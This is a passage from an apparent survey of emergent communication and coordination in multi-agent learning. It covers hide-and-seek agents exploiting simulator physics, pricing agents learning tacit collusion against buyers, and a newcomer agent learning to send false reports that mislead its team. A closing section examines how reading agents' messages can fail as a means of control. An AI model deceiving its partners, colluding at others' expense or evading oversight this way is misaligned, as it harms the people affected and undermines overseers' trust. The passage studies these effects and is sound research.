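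Coding agents also had the highest cross-play scores in the new Overcooked kitchens. In the kitchen where self-play agents fell from 154 to −55, programs written by one model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 138 with their own partners and 137 with programs from separate runs. Chirra and colleagues had told the models to write programs that would work with independently written partners. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models had larger gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores.

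General knowledge doesn't guarantee a shared convention, though. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models played a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal guarantees 5 points. One model treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while another took it to mean a dog.

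## Coordination without messages and under conflicting interests

The cooks in Overcooked coordinated by watching each other, and both earned the same points for every soup. Agents that compete, as teams or as individuals, can also learn to coordinate by watching each other. If competing agents can send messages, a sender may gain by misleading the receiver.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they can't send messages. The seekers have to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider gets +1 per step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if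 a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

The teams went through six strategies, most of them a response to the one before.

| Strategy | Training games before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | few |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter | about 100 million |
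| Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. Seekers can ride boxes because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and holds on to it moves the box too. Hiders also exploited the simulator, for example by using boxes as a shield while they left the play area.

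Within each team, the agents learned to share the work. Hiders often fetched one box each, and in a simpler version of the game one hider dragged the ramp indoors while another passed a box to a teammate. Baker and colleagues report that teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is weaker evidence, because two hiders would probably lock more boxes than one even if they ignored each other.

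The game score was the only feedback apart from a penalty for straying too far, so this was reward-only training in the loose sense. But the result depended heavily on the design. A centralised critic saw the whole environment during training, and without it the teams never got past using ramps with the same amount of compute. Team sizes, objects and walls varied from game to game, and only two stages appeared when the researchers fixed the team sizes and objects and removed the walls. The agents also shared one network, though separate networks reached all six stages with more training.

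In another version, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders learned from the reward to work closely together on a different plan. While the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Two hiders pushed, and a third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out.

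### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers set prices by Q-learning, each with its own profit as the reward. Each product costs 1 to make. If each seller chose the best price for the current round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each. The sellers can choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

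Each seller keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of charging price $a$ when $s$ is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the seller updates one of them:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\delta$ is the weight on future profits (0.95 in the main experiments), and $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience. The sellers choose prices at random at first and gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate.

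Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ the profit under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

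High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the sellers may just have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about a simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners restricted output even when they had no memory and so couldn't punish each other. To test for punishment, Calvano's team forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, the other then lowered its price by about 13%, to around 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their old level.

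Two further tests support this explanation. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When the weight on future profits fell to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. The high prices therefore depended on the sellers' ability to react to each other and on how much they valued future profits.

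The sellers have no message channel, but each observes the other's prices. A price cut is therefore indirect communication in Goldman and Zilberstein's sense.

The sellers also form conventions. They settled on the same constant price in only 28% of runs, and in the others they charged different prices or cycled through several prices. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, much as scores fall in cross-play. The new pairs adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original training time, and the profit gain recovered to somewhat below its original level.

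### Doubts about the simulations

One objection is that the learning is too slow to matter in practice. With mid-range settings, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable behaviour. At one round every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in a simulator before using it. The experiment with new pairs only partly supports the second reply, because sellers that had trained elsewhere coordinated badly at first.

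Another objection is that the set-up is unusually favourable to collusion. Two copies of the same simple algorithm learn in a stable market, with perfect information about each other's prices. Calvano and colleagues accept that coordination may be harder between different kinds of program. They varied the market, but only one feature at a time. The gain was still 70% with large random changes in demand and 71% with very unequal costs. It fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random, and price cuts were then profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

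Other researchers disagree about how far the result extends, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) review the dispute in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an early draft of a study of a real market. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the design of the algorithm affects how far prices rise. Hansen, Misra and Pai suggest that correlated mistakes could also explain high prices. Miklós-Thal and Tucker argue that better forecasts of demand can give sellers new reasons to undercut each other. The simulations show that programs can learn to collude from profit alone, but they don't show how often commercial software does so.

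### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change in real time, and the prices are public. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to them in 2017, according to trade publications. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to examine what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

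The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that about 20% of stations met this test and that most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

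Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as the quality of their managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Support from head office makes a station more likely to adopt, for reasons that should have little to do with that particular station. Using these predictions, the researchers estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

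The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. This fits weaker competition better than it fits improved forecasting, which should also have helped stations without competitors. Where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The 2021 draft adds that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, as one might expect if the software had to learn.

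Even so, these data can't establish that the software learned to collude from profit alone. The researchers didn't know which program each station used or how it worked. Competing stations may have bought the same program, which could have pooled their data or followed a price-matching rule written by its developers. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out. The team also says it knows of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. Researchers studying a real market see only the prices that stations charged, whereas in a simulation they can force a price cut and inspect each seller's table.

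### Coordination at the buyers' expense

The simulated sellers coordinate well if we judge them by their rewards, but they do so at the buyers' expense, and neither seller's reward includes the buyers' losses. A high score shows that agents have found a good solution to the problem the reward defines, which may not be a solution the people affected would want.

The hiders that trapped the seekers are a milder example, because the researchers had written a reward that allowed a plan they didn't expect. In the pricing simulation, the reward may be exactly what the sellers' owners want, and making the agents better at maximising it would not help the buyers.

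This kind of coordination is also hard to regulate, because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements and the programs exchange no messages for an investigator to find. Clark and Ershov note that a firm which adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the programs then learned to keep prices high. Both research teams therefore suggest testing the software itself in a simulated market. An authority could cut a competitor's price and see whether the program responds with a punishment that protects the high price. Like swapping a symbol to test a receiver, this would show how the program reacts without requiring anyone to interpret its internal workings.

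### How much free messages can convey

Lazaridou and Baroni list three features of linguistic messages that matter when interests differ: sending them doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, they don't commit the sender to anything, and the receiver can't verify them. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyses how much information cheap talk can convey when the sender and receiver want different things.

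Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere on a 10 km road. The driver wants to stop at the goal, but the guide wants the driver to stop 1 km beyond it. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual stopping point and the one they prefer. If the driver believed reports of an exact location, the guide would do best to add 1 km to each report, so the driver would have no reason to keep believing them.

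A less precise code can still work. The guide sends A if the goal is in the first 3 km and B if it is further on. The driver stops in the middle of the stretch that the message indicates, at 1.5 km for A and 6.5 km for B. If the goal is exactly at 3 km, the guide would like the driver to stop at 4 km, which is 2.5 km from either stopping point, so the two messages are equally good. The guide prefers A for nearer goals and B for more distant ones. Neither side can gain by changing its own rule.

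If $b$ is the gap between their preferred stopping points as a share of the road's length, a code that divides the road into $N$ stretches can be stable only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b<1 .$$

With a gap of 100 metres, the guide can distinguish up to seven stretches. With a gap of 1 km it can distinguish two, and at 2.5 km or more its messages can convey nothing. A larger conflict therefore makes messages coarser and eventually useless. However small the gap, it is also stable for the symbols to mean nothing and the driver to ignore them. The theorem describes which codes could last, but learners might not find the most informative one.

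### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The agents took turns proposing a division or accepting the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. Selfish agents earned the value of their own share, while prosocial agents earned the combined value of both shares.

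The agents had two channels. One showed each proposal to the other agent, and a proposal became binding once accepted. The other carried strings of symbols with no fixed meaning. If only the symbol channel was open, an agent had to decide whether to accept a proposal it couldn't see. The table gives the agents' combined reward as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Both channels |
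|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77 | 75 | 87 |
| Prosocial | 95 | 99 | 92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. They learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. Prosocial agents did best with symbols alone. A probe could identify the second agent's private values from their messages 81% of the time, compared with 25% for selfish agents and 20% without any messages. The first agent's messages revealed very little, so in effect the second agent reported its values and the first worked out a good division.

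The selfish and prosocial agents had the same channel and the same learning rule, so changing the reward was enough to make the symbols useful. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a small gap between interests still allows coarse communication, so Cao and colleagues overstate the result when they take it to predict no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. The selfish agents may also have failed to communicate because, as Cao and colleagues suggest, they had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a misleading message. Calvano's sellers, by contrast, had a memory and needed it to keep prices high.

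Knowing a partner's identity can also help a selfish agent exploit a cooperative partner. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with ten partners, only one of them prosocial, and then tested it with that one. When the agents could see each other's proposals, the selfish agent got 81% of its highest possible reward if partners were anonymous and 96% if they had name tags.

Researchers have done much less work on agents with no common goal. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study of them. In IC3Net, predators and prey could choose whether to communicate, and competing agents mostly learned not to.

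### Learning to mislead a team

A self-interested agent can sometimes gain more by communicating than by staying silent, especially if others already rely on its messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained cooperative teams that shared information over a differentiable channel. They then replaced one member with a newcomer rewarded only for its own success, and kept the other agents' policies fixed while it learned.

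In two of the tasks, six agents explored a map and earned a reward for each cell that nobody had visited before. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without occupying the same cell. The newcomer's weights $\theta^n$ changed in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n(s)\Big],$$

where $A^n$ measures how much better than expected things went for the newcomer, $z$ stands for all the agents' observations, and the sum includes every agent's actions. The newcomer's messages affect what the others do. Training therefore favours messages that lead the others to act in ways that benefit the newcomer. There is no reward for deception as such.

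The table gives the average reward per agent, for the rest of the team first and then for the newcomer.

| Task | Newcomer can't send messages | Newcomer sends messages | Team then retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the whole map | 58.6 and 45.5 | 45.6 and 103.7 | 60.8 and 32.9 |
| Exploring one side of the map | 47.5 and 27.6 | 34.8 and 90.9 | 50.8 and 10.4 |
| Reaching separate destinations | 28.0 and 17.8 | 8.9 and 37.7 | 27.1 and 5.6 |

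Sending messages more than doubled the newcomer's reward in every task. To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages, using the original team's code. The cooperative agents' messages matched what they saw, while the newcomer's misrepresented which cells it had covered. This distorted the other agents' estimates of how much of the map remained unexplored.

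In the exploration tasks, the messages mainly moved reward from the team to the newcomer. For the whole map, the six agents' total reward was about 339 without the newcomer's messages and about 332 with them. For one side, it was about 265 in both cases. In the destination task, the total for all 16 agents fell from about 438 to 171, so the newcomer gained far less than the others lost. When the agents weren't competing for the same cells, the newcomer's messages made no difference.

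The deception worked only because the other agents had already learned to act on reports of covered cells. Once Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team continue training, it recovered most of its losses, and the newcomer ended up worse off than when it couldn't send messages. This fits the logic of cheap talk, in which a receiver that can adapt has no reason to keep believing misleading reports. Many systems stop learning before deployment, however, and like the fixed team, they couldn't adapt to false reports. An outsider would still find such a team harder to exploit than the newcomer did, because the newcomer trained with error signals that passed through its teammates' networks.

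## Trials that add something to the reward

The negotiating agents in Cao and colleagues' study began to use their symbols once the reward counted both agents' gains. Designers can also keep the task reward and add other feedback, such as a bonus for messages that other agents act on or a penalty for messages unlike those a person would write. The agents then no longer learn from the task reward alone, but each addition helps to show what that reward had not determined.

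### Paying agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agents a bonus for changing what others do. For messages, the sender's reward becomes

$$r=\alpha e+\beta c,\qquad c=\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(a^j\mid m,s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j\mid s^j)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the task reward, $m$ the message and $s^j$ what agent $j$ observes. The first probability is for what $j$ does after this message, and the second is the average of that probability over the messages the sender might have sent instead. The influence $c$ is large if $j$ would have acted differently on another message.

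With the driver from the swapping test, every symbol the guide sends has an influence of 1.15 bits, even if the guide picks its symbols at random. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the general point that this bonus rewards an effect on others whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues reply that the receiver learns only from its own task reward. A driver that received random symbols would soon stop following them, and the guide's bonus would disappear.

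The tests used two games in which five agents collect apples, each for its own reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back slowly if the agents have picked too many. The table gives the agents' combined reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Learners with a penalty for unequal rewards, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
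| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |

Agents with the message bonus also did better for most of training than agents with the same channel but no bonus. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message-sending part of the network no task reward ($\alpha=0$), so any pressure to make the messages useful came from the receivers.

The bonus for actions led one agent in Cleanup to develop a signal without a communication channel. It moved only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements that there were apples outside their view.

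Jaques and colleagues compared 100 combinations of settings and random starting values to check that the messages helped the receivers. Agents influenced more often by messages also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is only moderate evidence, because a good learning rate, for example, could make agents better at both using messages and collecting apples.

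Jaques and colleagues' reply about random symbols also assumes that the receiver is still learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok's team was no longer learning, and the newcomer's false reports continued to influence it strongly. Jaques and colleagues point out that a liar loses influence only if the agents meet repeatedly.

The bonus is also poor at getting communication started. If a receiver ignores every symbol, no symbol influences it, and the sender has nothing to learn from. This may be why rewarding influence didn't help Eccles and colleagues' agents. The bonus doesn't favour one perfect code over another either, because relabelling the symbols for both agents doesn't change how much influence the symbols have.

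### Messages that describe what the sender sees

A sender can learn to say something informative before anyone listens if its messages have a training target of their own. In Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, this target is the sender's own observation. One network condenses the agent's view into a vector of features $\phi$, a second turns the features into a short string of bits, and a third tries to recover the features from the bits. Training reduces the error

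$$\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the reconstruction. The agents broadcast the bits and learn from the task reward how to act on what they receive. Each agent trains separately, with no centralised critic and no errors flowing back from receivers.

This simplifies the joint exploration problem. The guide's symbols depend on the sector from early in training, whatever the driver does, so the driver only has to learn how to respond to them.

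Lin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, two agents had to name the kind of object in each other's photograph. In the second, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a goal. The table gives the average reward for the first two tasks and the average number of steps for the third.

| Messages | Photographs | Doors | Steps to goal |
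|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The team then added a learned message policy on top of the autoencoder, so that the task reward also trained the messages. Performance fell on the first two tasks and stayed about the same on the third. They suspect that this change brought back the joint exploration problem. So on these tasks, the extra feedback worked better as a replacement for the reward in training the messages than as an addition to it.

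However, the sender then has no reason to be selective about what it reports. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately. On a narrow channel, this can leave too little room for what the receiver needs, as when the guide uses one of its 2 bits for the goal's colour.

The autoencoder doesn't determine which message stands for what either. If the encoder swaps two messages and the decoder swaps them back, the reconstruction is just as good. Lin and colleagues note that their agents need not use the same symbols for the same things, so each receiver has to learn its teammates' codes. A person working with the agents would have to learn them too.

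### Noise, budgets and compression

Designers can also disrupt or limit the channel agents use to communicate. Adding noise made the messages of Foerster and colleagues' agents split into two clear groups, and randomly replacing symbols forced Cope and Schoots's agents to agree on a code with each new partner. Limiting how much agents can send works differently, because it forces them to choose what to send.

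In *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, Karten (2023) trained agents to keep to a budget, which is the share of time steps on which they may send a message. The agents used prototypes, a fixed set of symbols that each correspond to a point in a continuous space. The table shows the results at two simulated traffic junctions.

| Budget | Messages sent, easy | Success, easy | Messages sent, medium | Success, medium |
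|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 99.3% | – | 95.9% |
| 70% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 68.2% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 95.9% | – | – |

On the easy junction, the cars could drop about 70% of their messages and lose only 1 percentage point. A gate that learned from the task when to send messages, as in IC3Net, was less reliable. In a small predator task, agents that always sent prototypes earned 2.18, agents with a learned gate earned 0.94, and agents with a budget earned 2.07. Kaman also had difficulty getting a learned gate to work.

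A budget limits how often agents speak. The information bottleneck, a principle from information theory, limits how much they say. The sender should maximise

$$I(M;Y)-\beta\,I(M;H),$$

where $M$ is the message, $H$ what the sender has observed, $Y$ what matters for the task, and $\beta$ the price of each bit. Suppose again that the guide sees one of four sectors and one of four colours, but now has room to report both. Reporting both gives $2-4\beta$, reporting only the sector gives $2-2\beta$, and silence gives 0. At any price between 0 and 1, the guide does best to report only the sector. Above 1, it does best to say nothing, so a designer who sets the price too high destroys the signal.

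This corrects the autoencoder's tendency to report everything, but all 24 perfect codes still have the same value because mutual information doesn't depend on how the symbols are named.

### How human language drifts

If no general pressure leads agents to a code that people can read, a designer can start them with one. The difficulty is then keeping it, because human-language messages can lose their ordinary meaning as agents train for task success. This loss is called language drift.

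Suppose the guide and the driver start with English words, but the driver often goes west on "east". The score rises by the same amount whether the driver learns the ordinary meaning or the guide starts saying "green" for east and the driver learns that instead. The relabelling argument shows only that finished codes earn the same reward whichever words they use. Drift can happen because the agents still have room to improve, and any change that helps the driver go the right way raises the score, even if it makes the words misleading to everyone else.

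*On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how Mike Lewis and colleagues dealt with drift in 2017, when they trained agents to negotiate in English. Agents trained only to imitate people wrote human-like messages but negotiated badly. Further training in self-play improved their results greatly, and the researchers avoided drift by alternating self-play with more imitation. They also kept the speaker's part of the network fixed during self-play, so that only the other parts could adapt to the task.

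In 2019, Jason Lee and colleagues added a visual task that tied the words to pictures. Another remedy is to penalize a language model for departing from its original wording.

### Examples first, then reward

Lowe and colleagues found that it is better for agents to learn from examples of human language before they learn the task together than afterwards. Some researchers had hoped to let a language emerge first and translate it later.

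The trials used two games. In one, a speaker described objects with six properties, using an artificial language with one word for each value of each property. In the other, a speaker described a photograph in English and a listener picked it out from ten. For a given number of examples, agents in both games did best when they used all the examples first.

One reason is that a language is hard to discover from nothing. Another is that emergent languages differ from human ones, so agents have to unlearn the emergent ones. The guide and the driver can illustrate the third, less obvious reason. Suppose people supply two examples from the engineer's table, A for north and B for east.

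- If the agents learn the examples first, self-play only has to assign C and D to south and west. That leaves two possible codes instead of 24, and one of them is the engineer's table.
- If self-play comes first, the agents might settle on C for north, A for east, B for south and D for west. The examples then correct north to A and east to B but don't mention south, so B now stands for both east and south. The driver goes east on B, and the score falls from 1 to 3/4.

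Lowe and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a small game with ten words. They also tried an ideal case in which the emergent languages had the same structure as the target language and differed only in labels and word order. Agents that began with these languages still needed three times as many examples as agents that began with the examples.

Starting with examples doesn't prevent drift, however. In the photograph game, a single round of examples followed by self-play did much worse than alternating between the two. Most rounds of self-play lowered the agents' performance with English, but the next round of examples raised it by more than it had fallen. Keeping the speaker fixed helped slightly.

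Examples therefore supply what the reward can't, and a few may be enough in a small game. But no set of examples covers every English sentence, and agents trained on 10,000 examples still varied in how well they understood one another.

### Messages that sit close to English

Agents can also keep their own kind of message while training pulls it towards English. The method LangGround, from Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, works as follows:

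1. Agents built on GPT-4 play a text version of the task, and the researchers record what they see, do and say.
2. A language network turns each recorded sentence into a vector of 256 numbers.
3. The learning agents play the original task and send vectors of the same length. When an agent's observation and action match a recorded case, training pulls its message towards the vector for the recorded sentence.
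4. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence whose vector is most similar.

The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\sum_{t,i}\big[1-\cos(c^i_t,d^i_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the task reward, $c^i_t$ is agent $i$'s message at step $t$, and $d^i_t$ is the vector for the recorded sentence. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

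Li and colleagues found no drop in task performance. One reason, they suggest, is that the recordings come from capable players, so the language loss also teaches the agents something about how to act. Letting the other methods learn from the recordings too would show how much this contributed.

Readability depended on how many situations the recordings covered. When the agents trained with all the recordings, their messages in new situations had a similarity of 0.775 to the messages GPT-4 would have generated. The similarity was 0.304 with half the recordings and 0.188 with a quarter.

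Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, try to make messages useful, compact and readable at once. Their agents send 32 bits per step, and the loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_A L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_R L_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_C L_{\text{contra}}.$$

$L_{\text{policy}}$ comes from the task reward. $L_{\text{align}}$ moves messages closer to recorded sentences, as in LangGround, and $L_{\text{recon}}$ is an autoencoder's error, as in Lin and colleagues' method. $L_{\text{contra}}$ makes messages that teammates send at about the same time similar to each other and different from messages in other episodes.

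The hardest test was a simulated rescue mission. Three specialists with different tools had to find and defuse bombs in five rooms, and each could see only its own room. The table gives Du and colleagues' results. BLEU measures how closely the translated messages match GPT-4's sentences, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Steps | Bits per step | BLEU | Steps with a GPT-4 teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
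| No messages | 38.3 | 0 | – | 31.2 |
| Autoencoder | 19.4 | 24 | – | 20.3 |
| LangGround | 19.1 | 8,192 | 0.42 | 23.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 14.9 | 32 | 0.51 | 18.7 |

The new method was the fastest, and its messages were the closest to GPT-4's. By Du and colleagues' own figures, the autoencoder needed slightly fewer bits for the whole mission (466 against 477), although they write that the new method sent the least.

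Readability didn't have to reduce the task score. In a predator task where agents could see only their own cell, removing the language loss lowered BLEU from 0.65 to 0.04 and slowed the team from 9.13 steps to 10.87. But doubling the language weight $\lambda_A$ from 0.5 to 1 also slowed the team, from 9.62 steps to 10.21.

Du and colleagues justify their loss with the information bottleneck and treat the reconstruction term as pressure to compress the message. That term seems to do the opposite, because a message that allows a better reconstruction contains more of what the sender saw. The compression more likely comes from the 32-bit limit.

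The tests with a GPT-4 teammate give little reason to assume that readable messages make better partners. The autoencoder's messages had no connection with English, yet its team finished sooner than LangGround's. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 24 missions and individual missions varied by about 10 steps. GPT-4 also stood in for human partners, so these tests don't show how well people would do with the messages.

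In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to produce and interpret descriptions of what they observe. They report that these agents did better on various tasks than agents using emergent messages, and worked better with new partners.

### People who learn the agents' symbols

Karten took the opposite approach and asked people to learn the agents' code. In one experiment, a person and an agent played a parent and a lost child who had to find each other. Some participants used prototypes and others used one-hot symbols, which are labels with no relation to one another. Those who used prototypes learned to communicate faster and better.

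The likely reason is that similar prototypes referred to nearby places and the screen arranged the symbols by similarity, so a participant who knew one symbol could guess what neighbouring symbols meant. Participants had to memorise each one-hot symbol separately. The agents' choice of symbols was still arbitrary, but people could use the pattern without learning every label.

In the second experiment, participants drove a car through a junction without seeing the other cars. Karten found that a moderate rate of messages led to the best team performance and the lowest mental workload. A program decoded the agents' code for the participants and marked the possible positions of other cars with warning triangles, so the result is better evidence of how much information people can use than of how readable the code was.

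### From readable messages to control

Control means being able to predict what a system will do, correct it when it goes wrong and limit what it can do. Being able to read agents' messages is enough to control them only if several further assumptions hold, and the experiments contain exceptions to each.

A readable message also has to be true. Li and colleagues tested their LangGround agents with prey in places left out of training. When the prey was at (1,1), the translated message put it at (1,0). This was presumably an error of translation or generalisation, but a reader would have looked in the wrong cell. Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer shows that training can also produce false messages. Its reports were in the team's usual code, and anyone who could decode that code would have been misled along with the team.

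A language loss doesn't guard against this, because it compares a message with what a language model generated in a similar situation, not with the facts. Li and colleagues note that a language model's hallucinations don't directly affect their agents' task performance. The hallucinations could still make the agents' messages less accurate, since the agents learn to imitate the language model's messages.

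A true message may also leave out something important. Eccles and colleagues' treasure finder typically reported on only one of the four tunnels, so an observer could have understood every report and known nothing about the other three. LangGround's translation may also omit something. If a message has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a sentence's vector, it has a component perpendicular to that vector that is 0.6 times as long as the message. This component may be noise, or it may contain information that the other agents use, since they receive the whole message vector. Replacing each message with the vector for its translation and checking whether the team does as well would help to distinguish these possibilities.

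Predicting the team's behavior also requires knowing what the receiver will do. In the matrix games in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, messages helped predict the sender's next action, but receivers mostly ignored them. Someone reading those messages could have predicted the sender's actions fairly well but been quite wrong about why the team behaved as it did.

When a person corrects an agent by sending it a message, the message's effect matters more than its wording. Eccles and colleagues steered their treasure collector by repeating a symbol that nobody had designed to be readable, after working out its effect from the agents' behaviour. A readable code makes it easier to guess which message to send, but the person still has to test the guess on the receiver. Corrections may also wear off. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025), a language model that imitates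 a human supervisor intervenes every 200 steps, and each intervention typically affects the agents for about 120 steps.

A limit on communication can be enforced without interpreting the messages, since a channel that carries 32 bits can't carry 33. A limit that agents only learn to respect is weaker. On the easy junction, Karten's cars sent messages on 58.8% of steps when their limit was 50%. Even a strict limit on messages doesn't necessarily limit what a team can do together. Chauhan and Bera's humanoids carried their box almost perfectly without sending messages, and Calvano and colleagues' sellers kept prices high without any communication channel.

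## Experiments and field observations with language-model agents

Agents built on large language models already share a human language, so they don't have to invent a code. A guide can write "the goal is in the east", and a driver can act on that before either has received any reward. This mostly removes the joint exploration problem. But it also makes good communication weak evidence of what the reward taught the agents, since they learned most of how to communicate from human text.

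New codes can still form, sometimes without training. A language model's input includes the earlier messages in a conversation, so if the guide writes "from now on, B means east", the driver can follow B in the next round. Neither network has changed, so the code exists only in the record of the conversation, and deleting the record removes it. Training by reward changes the networks themselves, so new habits carry over into conversations that start from scratch, as language drift did in earlier agents. Someone who sees only the messages may not be able to tell whether a code came from training.

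### A sick alien and a doctor on the phone

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how codes develop between language models. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes the main task. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls ill on Earth. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine observes the patient and has to report the symptoms to a doctor, who knows the medicine but can't observe the patient. The doctor has to send back instructions, and the patient gets worse the longer the exchange takes. Unlike the guide and the driver, the stranger and the doctor each have information that the other needs.

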